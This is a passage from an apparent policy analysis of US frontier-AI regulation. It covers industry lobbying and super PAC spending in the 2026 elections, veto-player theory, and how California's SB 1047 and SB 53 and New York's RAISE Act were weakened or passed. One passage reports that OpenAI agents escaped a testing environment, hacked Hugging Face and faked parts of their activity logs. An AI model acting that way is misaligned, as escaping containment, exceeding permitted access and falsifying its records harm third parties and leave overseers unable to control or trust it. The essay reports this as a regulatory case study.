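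Tran and colleagues tested one of those channels, information, on a much larger body of evidence. Companies know more than regulators about their own models, and could in theory swamp an agency with technical material that no one else can match. The researchers collected 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal requests and proposals about AI, then used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. This is evidence against capture through written comments, but it doesn't rule out influence in private meetings. The study also didn't measure what agencies did with the comments. Earlier research that Tran and colleagues review found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have disproportionate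 influence on final rules.

### Five companies' positions since 2023

What companies ask for is the easiest of these observations to check, and they have asked for different things.

OpenAI's position changed the most. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license models above some level of capability and be able to withdraw the licence, which is a strong rule by the standard set earlier. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, and in March 2025 it asked the White House for a voluntary partnership between developers and the federal government, with relief from state laws. It agreed that summer to sign the EU's Code of Practice, but signing is a way of complying with a law that binds OpenAI whether or not it signs.

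One possible explanation is regulatory capture: OpenAI wanted licences while it was far ahead and lost interest once rivals caught up. A simpler explanation is that supporting a general proposal commits a company to nothing, whereas a bill has deadlines and penalties. Under either explanation, a company's support for regulation deserves little weight until there is a specific bill.

Anthropic has supported regulation more consistently. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommended a testing and auditing regime to the Senate in July 2023. In October 2024, in *The Case for Targeted Regulation*, the company urged governments to act within eighteen months. It endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. The heavier duties in that law spare smaller developers, so it would do little to keep start-ups out, and Anthropic's endorsement is weak evidence of capture in Stigler's sense. The law also required little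 that Anthropic wasn't already doing, and a company can benefit from such a law if it makes a stricter one less likely.

In a June 2023 submission to the Commerce Department, Google argued against a new "Department of AI". It preferred that existing regulators deal with AI in their own fields, with technical guidance from a central agency. In 2025 it asked for a federal law to override state rules on frontier models. It also signed the EU's Code that year, while complaining that the AI Act could slow Europe down.

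Meta joined the voluntary commitments that the White House negotiated in July 2023, and it has consistently defended the right to release model weights openly. It opposed SB 1047, refused to sign the EU's Code in July 2025 and started its own political committees for state elections later that year.

Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone in the field, so a rule on models affects it mainly through its customers. Its chief scientist, Bill Dally, told the Senate in September 2023 that uncontrollable general AI was science fiction. Nvidia has fought hardest over export controls, which limit where it can sell. It attacked the Biden administration's broad chip export rule in January 2025. In December 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, also warned that separate rules in every state would bring the industry to a halt.

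Most of this looks like obstruction. Google, Meta and Nvidia have the resources to comply with almost any rule, so if the pure capture theory were right, they would ask for costly ones. Capture explains the exception of 2023 better than it explains the years since. A milder version of the theory, in which companies steer laws towards what they already do, is harder to dismiss, because CSIS found that the state laws that passed mostly copied the companies' existing practice.

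### Lobbying

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) by POGO, a government watchdog. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Meta spent $5.9 million from July to September, the most of any large technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

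The growth in lobbying spending comes from the newer companies. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million and OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, much as in earlier years. These figures come from Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report. Issue One's *Big Tech Injects Huge Sums Into Influence Operations* (2026), which counted more organizations, put spending by 11 technology companies and their trade associations at $20 million for the first quarter.

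None of these totals measures opposition to safety rules, because companies also lobby about government contracts, chip exports and data centres, and Anthropic has lobbied for some rules. POGO notes that some of the companies favour more oversight.

Companies also spend surprisingly little on lobbying. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), a critical study by a group that campaigns for tighter election law, values OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each. A rule that reduced Anthropic's value by a tenth of one percent would cost its owners about $1 billion, nearly 300 times what the company spent on lobbying in half a year. If a few million dollars could reliably stop such a rule, companies ought to be spending far more. Either they don't expect the proposed rules to cost them much, or they doubt that more lobbying would help. The economist Gordon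 Tullock raised the same puzzle about American politics in general decades ago.

### The super PACs

Companies and their executives have put much more money into American elections, mostly through super PACs, which are committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Campaign Legal Center counts over $180 million in contributions from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and to "dark money" groups, which don't disclose their donors.

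The largest network is Leading the Future, which started in August 2025. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million, according to Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*. The network supports light regulation and one national standard that overrides state laws. Its supporters argue, as Stigler did, that regulation entrenches incumbents. That argument fits the interests of investors in start-ups better than those of Brockman, whose company is an incumbent.

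The rival network, Public First, wants binding rules for frontier developers. Gage reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's associated nonprofit, Public First Action, while Amodei and Anthropic researchers gave to the network's super PACs. Sledge (2026) adds in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending Anthropic's money on elections. Both networks have one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans because they may need votes from either party.

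A third group, Guardrails Alliance, whose donors include AI workers and teachers' unions, has less money and a different purpose. It wants to make the industry's money so politically damaging that candidates refuse it. Tomorrow Together, run by Democratic campaign veterans, also spends against candidates it sees as allies of the industry.

Advocates of regulation spent more than their opponents through AI-focused super PACs. Gage attributes $72.3 million to these PACs up to November 6, 2026, of which groups wanting stronger rules spent $44.4 million and Leading the Future's side spent $27.9 million. These figures contradict the AI safety campaigner Brendan Steinhauser, who told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". They also conflict with Olson's theory, which predicts that the side with diffuse benefits will raise almost no money. That side could spend this much because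 much of its money came from a few donors with strong convictions or a company's interests, while the general public gave little.

### The 2026 elections

Leading the Future's biggest fight was in June, in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Sataua reports that the group spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, and the campaign against him may have worked as a warning to other legislators. But the seat did not go to an opponent of regulation. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, as Stan (2026) points out in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

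After that, the networks became cautious. Shortly before the November election, Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

The headlines after the election combined AI with cryptocurrency, whose companies have used super PACs in the same way for longer. Together the two industries spent $250 million, and most of what they spent in races where money could have made a difference backed losers, according to White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*. But crypto accounted for $170 million of the total, and AI for only about $80 million. By the day after the vote, the industries' side had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called, according to White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*. The industries had spent $74.7 million on the losing side, and about six-sevenths of that was crypto money in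 the Ohio Senate race alone. AI groups had backed the losing side in six of the nine races, but had spent only about $7 million doing so.

The industries prefer to count the races their candidates won. Fairshake, the main crypto network, said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. White found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were already the favourites and 10 of the 18 competitive races. About half of Fairshake's $154.5 million went to candidates who lost.

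The candidate Leading the Future backed most heavily in the general election, the Republican Darline Graham, lost South Carolina's Senate race. Groups linked to it spent $4.8 million on her, and her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Leading the Future also backed losing Republicans in Montana and North Carolina. Gage says that it lost every competitive race it entered, but Sataua's list of competitive races includes a win in Florida's 25th district, where it supported the Democrat Jared Moskowitz. Public First spent over three times as much on his Republican opponent.

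Public First's own results depended on the party. Counting the candidates whom Gage and Sataua name, but leaving out Leading the Future's safe seats and San Francisco's, the record is:

| Network | Democrats who won | Republicans who won |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 1 of 1 | 0 of 3 |
| Public First | 3 of 3 | 1 of 5 |

The two networks wanted opposite things from Congress, but the Democrats backed by each won, while the Republicans mostly lost. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night, and a candidate's party predicted the result much better than which side of the AI industry had paid for the advertisements. All eleven candidates targeted by Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together lost, but most were Republicans, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the national swing.

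Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, won the San Francisco seat with Public First's support. His win and Bores's defeat are conflicting evidence on whether writing an AI safety law hurts a politician's career.

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", although most of the Republicans it backed had lost. Leading the Future, which has just over $20 million left, described its work as a "multi-cycle effort" and pointed to 2028. Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

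Some evidence suggests that the money had become a burden to the people who received it. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with advertisements about holding technology companies to account, including one advertisement that attacked the North Carolina Republican for her super PAC support. Tech Oversight had found two such advertisements in total from 2020 to 2024. The group campaigns against large technology companies and wants Democrats to keep using the message, so it has an interest in the finding. The count is good evidence that campaigns expected the attack to work, since they usually test a message before paying to air it, but it doesn't show whether the attack won votes. Most of the advertisements were also about data centres, the cost of living and corruption in Washington, so the winners have not necessarily promised anything on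 frontier safety.

### How much the money explains

Campaign Legal Center makes the strongest claim about money's influence on policy. It argues that a tiny group of donors drowns out everyone else, and that companies tend to get the policies they paid for. It says the industry first spent heavily on Donald Trump's incoming administration and got influence over policy in return. The administration has resisted binding rules, but Trump's party already leaned towards light regulation, so some donors may have paid for policies they would have got anyway.

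Election results can't show how much influence the money buys, because donors aren't only trying to change who wins. White describes a strategy of giving modest sums to near-certain winners to buy or reward loyalty. A member of Congress who would have won anyway may still take the donor's call. Spending can also scare legislators into dropping a bill after they see what Bores went through. Spending reports don't show that influence, and nobody has measured it for AI. White argues that Fairshake's defeats have reduced the fear, and the same reasoning should apply to Leading the Future.

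Political spending doesn't explain several parts of the record well. Congress passed no frontier safety law in the years before Leading the Future existed, so the super PACs can't explain that. California, New York and Illinois enacted laws while the industry was spending more than ever, and the Illinois House voted unanimously for audits. The side that wanted rules spent more in the 2026 elections, but there are still no federal rules.

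Concentrated costs explain why companies lobby on every bill and why the bills that pass tend to be ones they can accept, but not why a divided industry, facing a worried public and well-funded opponents, so often gets the outcome its more reluctant members want. Research on lobbying in general suggests that those members benefit from the difficulty of changing existing policy. Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 policy issues in Washington for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) and found only a weak link between a side's resources and its success. Wealthy interests were often on both sides, as they are with AI, and existing policy usually survived. Changing the law requires a series of people to agree, and opponents need to persuade only one of them to refuse.

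## Many parties who can block or weaken a bill

The political scientist George Tsebelis uses the term "veto player" for anyone who can stop a change in policy by refusing to agree to it. Presidents and legislative chambers have this power under a constitution. Others have it through politics, such as a small party whose support a coalition government needs to survive. In *Veto Players* (2002), Tsebelis argued that policy gets harder to change as the number of veto players grows and their aims diverge. A lobby group, however rich, is not a veto player and can block a bill only by persuading one.

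A California bill usually has to pass a policy committee, the appropriations committee and a floor vote in each house, and then needs the governor's signature. If each of these seven approvals is 80% likely and independent of the others, the chance of getting them all is:

0.8⁷ ≈ 21%

If a bill must pass seven stages and has an independent 80% chance at each, it fails about four times in five. But real approvals aren't independent. Legislators follow the same news, hear from the same lobbyists and often belong to the same party, so a bill that pleases one committee will probably please the next. Suppose the political mood is favourable half the time, when each approval is 95% likely, and unfavourable the other half, when each is 65% likely. Each approval is still 80% likely on average, but the chance of passing all seven stages rises to about 37%. If all seven stages always agreed, that chance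 would be 80%.

The calculation also treats the bill as fixed, although its sponsor can change it to win over opponents. Suppose strictness runs from 0 (no law) to 10, and each veto player accepts any bill that is closer to its ideal than having no law. The sponsor wants 8, the legislature wants 6 and the governor wants 2. The governor would veto a bill at 8, which is six points from the governor's ideal, because having no law is only two points away. A bill just under 4 would pass. The sponsor gets about half of what it wanted, and the most reluctant veto player sets the limit. Adding three committees that want 5 would change nothing, because they would accept anything the governor accepts, but adding one that wants no law would block every bill.

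### Who wants what

Most of the parties to a frontier AI bill have no veto. Of those below, only governors do.

| Party | What it usually wants | What it tends to resist |
|---|---|---|
| Large developers | Rules close to their existing practice, and the same everywhere | Liability and outside control over releases |
| Start-ups and their investors | Exemptions, and freedom to build on other companies' models | Fixed compliance costs |
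| Open-source developers | Freedom to publish model weights | Responsibility for what others do with a copy |
| Academics | Access to models and computing power | Limits on open research |
| AI safety groups | Audits, incident reports and powers to stop a model | Exemptions for models that a company uses only internally |
| Groups concerned with present harms | Action on discrimination, surveillance and fraud | Bills that deal only with future disasters |
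| Child-safety groups | Limits on chatbots that children use | Weaker rules for companies that promise to police themselves |
| Unions | Job protection and a say in how employers use AI | Automation without negotiation |
| Copyright holders | Disclosure of training data, and payment for it | Exceptions that let developers train for free |
| Governors | Safety, investment and credit for both | Anything that might drive companies away |

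Some of these aims conflict. A developer can switch off a model on its own servers, but it can't recall copies that people have downloaded, so a strict shutdown rule would in effect restrict open release. Start-ups want exemptions for small companies, while safety groups worry that a small company could build something dangerous.

Groups that want stricter rules also compete with each other. A law about incidents that kill more than fifty people doesn't help a tenant rejected by biased software, or an illustrator whose work a developer used for training without paying. The groups could support each other's bills, but legislators have limited time, and every clause added to a bill gives somebody a new reason to object.

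Governors have to consider all of these parties. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) opens by noting that 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are based in the state. California therefore has unusual power over the industry, but its governor also has more to lose than most.

### SB 1047

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing to train, along with some expensive modified versions. The State Assembly's 2024 analysis described the bill's targets as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist", so the bill is a very clear example of early regulation.

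A later analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) lists the bill's main requirements. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol before training began, build in a way to shut the model down, assess its risks, and submit to outside audits. The bill would have prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and would have created a Board of Frontier Models for oversight. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to check who their customers were. Experts told CSIS that even firm European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

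California state senator Scott Wiener weakened his AI safety bill, SB 1047, in August 2024, after Anthropic had proposed changes. The amended bill would no longer have let the attorney general seek penalties before harm had occurred or become imminent, but it would still have let the attorney general ask a court to stop a dangerous practice. Developers would have had to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. The amendments also removed criminal penalties for false statements to the state, cut back the planned regulator, and exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million modifying an existing model.

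These concessions won over some critics. Anthropic said the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, and Elon Musk, who owns a competing developer, supported it. So did the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, several safety groups and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. OpenAI, Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the start-up incubator Y Combinator and the Stanford AI researcher Fei-Fei Li stayed opposed. *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024) observes that open-source academics and smaller companies largely kept up their opposition despite substantive concessions. In the example above, they would be players who want 0, so only withdrawing the bill could satisfy them.

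The bill passed the Senate by 32 votes to 1 in May and the Assembly by about three to one in August. Once the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes, only the governor could still stop it. Eight of California's members of Congress, who had no vote on the bill, took the unusual step of intervening on state legislation, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024.

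In his veto message, Newsom wrote that the bill "could give the public a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards even to basic functions, whether or not anyone was using the model in a high-risk setting. He agreed with Wiener that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted rules based on evidence of what AI systems can do.

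Newsom's complaint about small models is hard to reconcile with SB 53, which he signed a year later. SB 53 has the same compute threshold and adds a revenue test, so its heavier duties are even less likely to apply to a small but dangerous model. A defender of Newsom could say that a disclosure law promises less protection and so creates less false security. The burden on companies may also have mattered more to him than his message suggests.

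California's legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house. But the bill had passed the Assembly by a smaller majority, and the legislature had not overridden a governor's veto in more than forty years.

### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to study frontier models. Li, who had opposed SB 1047, co-led the group. Its final report, published in June 2025, recommended more transparency, third-party evaluations, whistleblower protections and incident reporting. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a guide to SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government the means to check what they say. The report also gave legislators a good idea of what the governor would sign, which they had lacked in 2024.

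Wiener then expanded SB 53, which had begun as a bill about whistleblowers and public computing. A release on the California Senate's website presented it as turning the companies' voluntary commitments into law. The bill was still fairly strong in the summer. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* notes that, starting in 2027, the attorney general could have changed the definition of a large developer, and a July amendment required outside audits.

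Both provisions were gone by September. Wiener told a hearing that the attorney general would no longer be able to issue regulations, according to a transcript published by CalMatters. The Department of Technology would instead recommend changes to the legislature each year. Under the amendments, developers' assessments of models they use only internally would also be confidential. Under the final law, developers send summaries of these assessments to the state's emergency office every three months, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*.

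*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that the protection for whistleblowers also became narrower. The protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer elsewhere in the company who notices something alarming may not qualify. A contractor, whom SB 1047 would have protected, may not qualify either.

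Civil society groups, unions, AI safety groups and Anthropic supported the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which represent technology companies, opposed it, and three other business associations said they would oppose it unless the legislature amended it. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded these positions but warned that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest amendments. The Assembly voted 45 to 7 for the bill, according to a floor analysis from the California Legislature (2025). Newsom signed it exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

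### The RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California's legislature passed SB 53, but Governor Kathy Hochul didn't sign it until December. A New York governor can agree to sign a bill if legislative leaders promise to amend it early the next year, an arrangement called a chapter amendment. Hochul could therefore get much of the bill rewritten without vetoing it.

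The June version prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final text has no such ban, and its maximum fines are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million. CSIS reports that an early version also required third-party audits, which met fierce opposition, and protected whistleblowers, but the final text does neither.

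The act's coverage also changed. An earlier version applied to developers that had spent $100 million training a model, and to some cheap "distilled" models, which learn from the outputs of a larger one. CSIS thinks the legislators probably had the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model in mind. The final text instead copies California's revenue test, which exempts small companies but also any laboratory that has raised billions from investors and sells nothing.

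Some of the late changes strengthened the act. They added loss of control to the list of catastrophic risks, lowered the threshold from 100 deaths to 50 deaths or serious injuries, and created the oversight office and gave it the power to make rules.

The table compares SB 53 with SB 1047, and the final RAISE Act with its own earlier versions.

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (enacted) | RAISE Act (final text) |
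|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Included | Kept | Kept |
| Outside audits | Included | Dropped, after a brief return in July 2025 | Dropped |
| Ability to shut a model down | Included | Dropped | Never included |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Included | Dropped | Dropped |
| Duties on computing providers | Included | Dropped | Never included |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Kept for some employees | Dropped |
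| Dedicated oversight body | Included | Dropped | Added |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | Usually 15 days | Usually 72 hours |
| Loss of control as a named risk | Absent | Added | Added |
| Plan for a public computing cluster | Included | Kept | Never included |

### The two laws in 2026

Only SB 53 has much of a record so far, because the RAISE Act doesn't bind developers until January 2027. The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, when a watchdog group said OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) described the case as a possible first test of the law. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied.

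A more serious test came in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 700 agents took part. At a hearing on August 10, an official from the state's emergency office said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. The attack injured nobody, so only the clause on models that deceive their developers could have applied. The agents had faked parts of their activity logs, but whether this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk is debatable, so the official's reading is defensible.

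OpenAI then asked that SB 53 "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had opposed SB 53 before it passed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, describes claims that the company misled the public and created a public nuisance. The state could probably have made those claims even if SB 53 had never passed.

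Newsom has returned to ideas from the bill he vetoed. In September he signed a law creating a register of AI auditors, along with the voluntary scheme for independent assessors. In an executive order on September 18, he asked for advice on placing independent verifiers inside the large developers' labs, requiring a "kill switch", and widening the definition of a reportable incident. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) attributes the change to growing public alarm.

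The resulting recommendations go beyond SB 1047 in places. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists state safety standards, mandatory outside testing, a state power to order an emergency shutdown, and a power to limit AI systems that design their own successors. On December 1, Newsom said four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations and that he expected to issue another executive order the following week, according to KQED's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026). His term ends in early January, so unless the bills pass very quickly, they will need his successor's signature.

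### Did compromise ruin these laws or make them possible?

Critics say compromise removed the parts that would have protected people. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that technology industry lobbying weakened SB 53. Pho reports that Wiener thinks Newsom should have signed the original bill.

The Hugging Face attack supports them. SB 1047's definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. If OpenAI's models were above the bill's thresholds, the company would probably have had to report the attack within 72 hours. Outside audits would also have started in January 2026, six months before the attack, though an auditor might easily have missed the problem.

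The fair comparison for SB 53 is with no law at all, because Newsom vetoed SB 1047. That comparison is a much stronger defense of the compromises than the claim that they produced the only early rules that exist. The claim is literally false, because the EU has its AI Act and Illinois requires audits. But the Illinois law partly supports the compromises' defenders, because Ziosi credits SB 53 with inspiring it. Illinois legislators could add audits to a framework that another large state had already adopted.

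Both sides could be right. The removed provisions may have been the most protective ones, and Newsom may not have signed any bill unless some of them were removed. It is much less clear that every concession was necessary. Newsom's experts had recommended third-party evaluations, and the governor of Illinois signed compulsory audits into law ten months after Newsom signed SB 53. Perhaps Newsom would have accepted audits in 2025 too, in which case the legislature did not need to drop them.

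A weak law can also make it harder to pass a stronger one later. On the same scale from 0 to 10, suppose a scare moves the governor's ideal from 2 to 5. With no law in place, the governor would now accept anything below 10, so the sponsor could get the full 8. If a law at 4 already exists, the governor compares each new bill with that law and accepts nothing above 6. By taking the earlier compromise, the sponsor gets some protection in the meantime but ends up with a weaker law after the scare.

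There is little sign of this drawback in California, though it is real in theory. The November recommendations are stricter than SB 1047 in some respects, and SB 53 gives them a basis, since a verifier can check a company's safety framework only if the company has one. The model leaves out this kind of learning. But these are only recommendations, and the stricter ones have not yet faced the opposition that got audits removed from SB 53.

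### Do broad coalitions help?

Safety groups can't pass a law alone, so they have usually joined with unions, child-safety groups and others who distrust the industry. In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, Leicht argues that safety groups gain little from these alliances. He expects that as AI affects more people's lives, voters will worry about jobs and children rather than catastrophic risk, which would make safety groups a minor partner in the coalition.

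Leicht accepts that such coalitions are good at blocking legislation. In 2025 a very broad one helped to defeat a proposed ban on state AI laws, which would have stopped every member's favourite bill. Agreeing on what to pass is harder. A child-safety group has no particular reason to support a clause about biological weapons when it could have a simpler bill about chatbots. Leicht doubts that the other groups would risk their own gains to save that clause if dropping it in the last week of negotiations would end the industry's opposition. He adds that a super PAC too weak to defeat a popular bill could still get an obscure clause removed, and that allies might start avoiding safety groups because those groups attract spending by opponents.

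Alliances can damage a group's reputation too. In his 2024 essay, Leicht worried that critics could dismiss support for SB 1047 from groups like SAG-AFTRA as self-interest, though he conceded that the bill also had sincere supporters across the political spectrum. He would have preferred advocates to focus early on expert bodies such as the AI safety institutes, which provoke less opposition and can advise legislators when the risks become clearer.

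Leicht sets out the usual reply, that a minor partner still has some influence. Safety groups might persuade the sponsors of a child-safety bill to give more power to the federal government's AI testing centre, or add transparency duties to a bill about jobs. He argues that nobody will defend these additions when they become inconvenient. That is plausible, but it applies mainly to clauses attached to bills about something else. Frontier safety was the main subject of SB 53, and unions and civil society groups supported it anyway. The bill did lose its audits, but the breadth of its coalition doesn't explain this well, because SB 1047 also had a broad coalition and kept its audits.

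Some of Leicht's predictions have also been wrong. In 2024 he expected the opponents of SB 1047 to return better organised and more effective. But he later wrote, when discussing preemption, that the industry's side "shrugged and accepted" SB 53, although that was an easier bill to accept. He also expected that safety groups could not match the industry's election money, but in 2026 the safety side spent more. Kuang reports that the hackings of 2026 captivated the public, so voters can evidently worry about frontier safety itself.

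His preferred alternative has a mixed record. The Trump administration dropped "safety" from the name of the US AI Safety Institute, which is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Yet CSIS reports that the centre now has agreements with five leading developers to test models before release, which is more outside testing than SB 53 or the RAISE Act requires. The agreements are voluntary, so any of the five companies could leave.

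## Party polarisation and the dispute over state laws

In American politics, the people who can block a law usually divide by party, so commentators often blame polarisation when Congress fails to act. Issue polarisation means that supporters of different parties move apart on a policy question, as Americans have on abortion and climate change. Affective polarisation means that they dislike and distrust each other, which can happen even when they want the same policies.

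Congress can also ignore a policy that both parties' voters want, because few of them base their vote on it. Political scientists call such an issue low-salience. Suppose 80% of a district's 100,000 voters support outside audits of AI models, but only 1% would switch their vote over the question. If those 1,000 voters also split 80 to 20, a candidate who backs audits gains 800 votes and loses 200, a net gain of 600 that one hostile advertising campaign could cancel.

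Polls can help tell these explanations apart. If the issue itself is polarised, Republicans and Democrats should give very different answers about safety rules. If the problem is mutual dislike, they should agree about the rules until they learn which party wrote them or would enforce them. If the problem is low salience, large majorities in both parties should support the rules, but politicians should be able to safely ignore those majorities.

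### What voters want

In April and May 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 American adults whether the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI then developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. Maintaining the rules won by 80% to 9%, with the support of 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans. The wording probably increased that support, since "maintain" suggests that the rules already exist and data security is popular by itself. The parties might have divided more if the question had mentioned lost jobs or higher taxes.

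In June 2025, the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more excited, more concerned, or equally both. Half of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited. Republicans had been more concerned than Democrats in Pew's earlier surveys, so the parties had converged. But "daily life" covers much more than catastrophic risk, and someone who worries about fake videos may not care about audits.

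Pew did find a partisan gap when it asked a different question. In March 2025, it asked 3,605 adults how much they trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Just over half of Republicans had at least some trust, compared with just over a third of Democrats. Donald Trump had returned to office two months earlier, so the gap may reflect opinions of him more than of AI.

Gallup also asks Americans every month to name the country's most important problem, and in 2025 hardly anyone named AI. Low salience therefore best describes public opinion that year, with some affective polarisation over who would regulate AI. It describes 2026 less well because data centres and money from technology companies became campaign issues, although neither is the same as frontier safety.

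### How parties abroad talk about AI

Politicians can polarise before their voters do, so their speeches are worth examining. For *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. They used a language model to find those about AI and work, and to classify whether each speaker saw a threat or an opportunity and what the speaker wanted done. The study is about jobs, so it is only indirect evidence about catastrophic risk.

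Of the responses speakers proposed, 55.2% were about investing in AI or helping people adopt it, 21.8% about regulating or restricting it, and 20.6% about training. Only 2.3% were about compensating workers who lose out, which surprised the researchers because most theories of automation politics start from compensation. Conservative, liberal and Christian-democratic parties overwhelmingly favoured adoption, social democrats leaned towards it, the radical left mostly wanted restrictions, and greens split evenly.

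This is a recognisable conflict between left and right, but even in 2026 fewer than one speech in a hundred was about AI and work. After allowing for ideology, country and year, Chueri and Törnberg also found that governing parties were more likely than opposition parties to call AI an opportunity and less likely to call it a threat. If American parties behave the same way, some of their disagreement could reverse when the other party wins the White House.

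The American pattern differs most on the radical right. In the parliaments studied, radical-right parties sided with the mainstream right on adoption, even though workers exposed to automation are more likely to vote for them. In the United States, some of the industry's fiercest critics are right-wing populists.

### Divisions inside each party

Some Republicans, including Senator Ted Cruz of Texas and David Sacks, the investor who advised Trump on AI in 2025, want AI to develop faster. They think regulation helps China and see state laws as the most urgent threat to AI development. Populists such as Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and the broadcaster Steve Bannon distrust the large technology companies and don't want Congress to give them any protection. Republican state officials have their own reason to defend state laws, since a governor who has signed laws on AI and children would lose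 them if the federal government overrode them, whatever that governor thinks of the industry.

Democrats are similarly split. Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly to protect California's industry, and Governor Jared Polis of Colorado spoke in favour of a federal pause on state AI laws, though his own state had passed one of the broadest. On the other side, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, warned in an October 2025 report that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs within a decade. He and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez later introduced the bill to halt new AI data centres.

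These divisions produce alliances across party lines. In September 2025, Hawley, a conservative Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a liberal Democrat from Connecticut, proposed requiring developers to put advanced models through a testing programme at the Department of Energy before releasing them. That rule is much stronger than anything California has enacted.

### Three attempts to override state laws

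Preemption means federal law overriding state law on the same subject. The dispute over it is a good test of how much party matters, because most of the AI laws at stake are state laws and both parties govern states.

In May 2025 the House passed a tax and spending bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state laws on AI, with no federal rules to replace them. Forty attorneys general from both parties objected, as did seventeen Republican governors led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the bill, said she hadn't known the ban was in it and would have voted no if she had.

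In the Senate, Cruz tied the ban to federal broadband money so that the ban could stay in a budget bill. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican whose state protects musicians against AI imitation, negotiated a five-year version with some exemptions. She then withdrew her support and joined Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, in an amendment to remove the ban. The Senate adopted the amendment by 99 votes to 1 on July 1, 2025.

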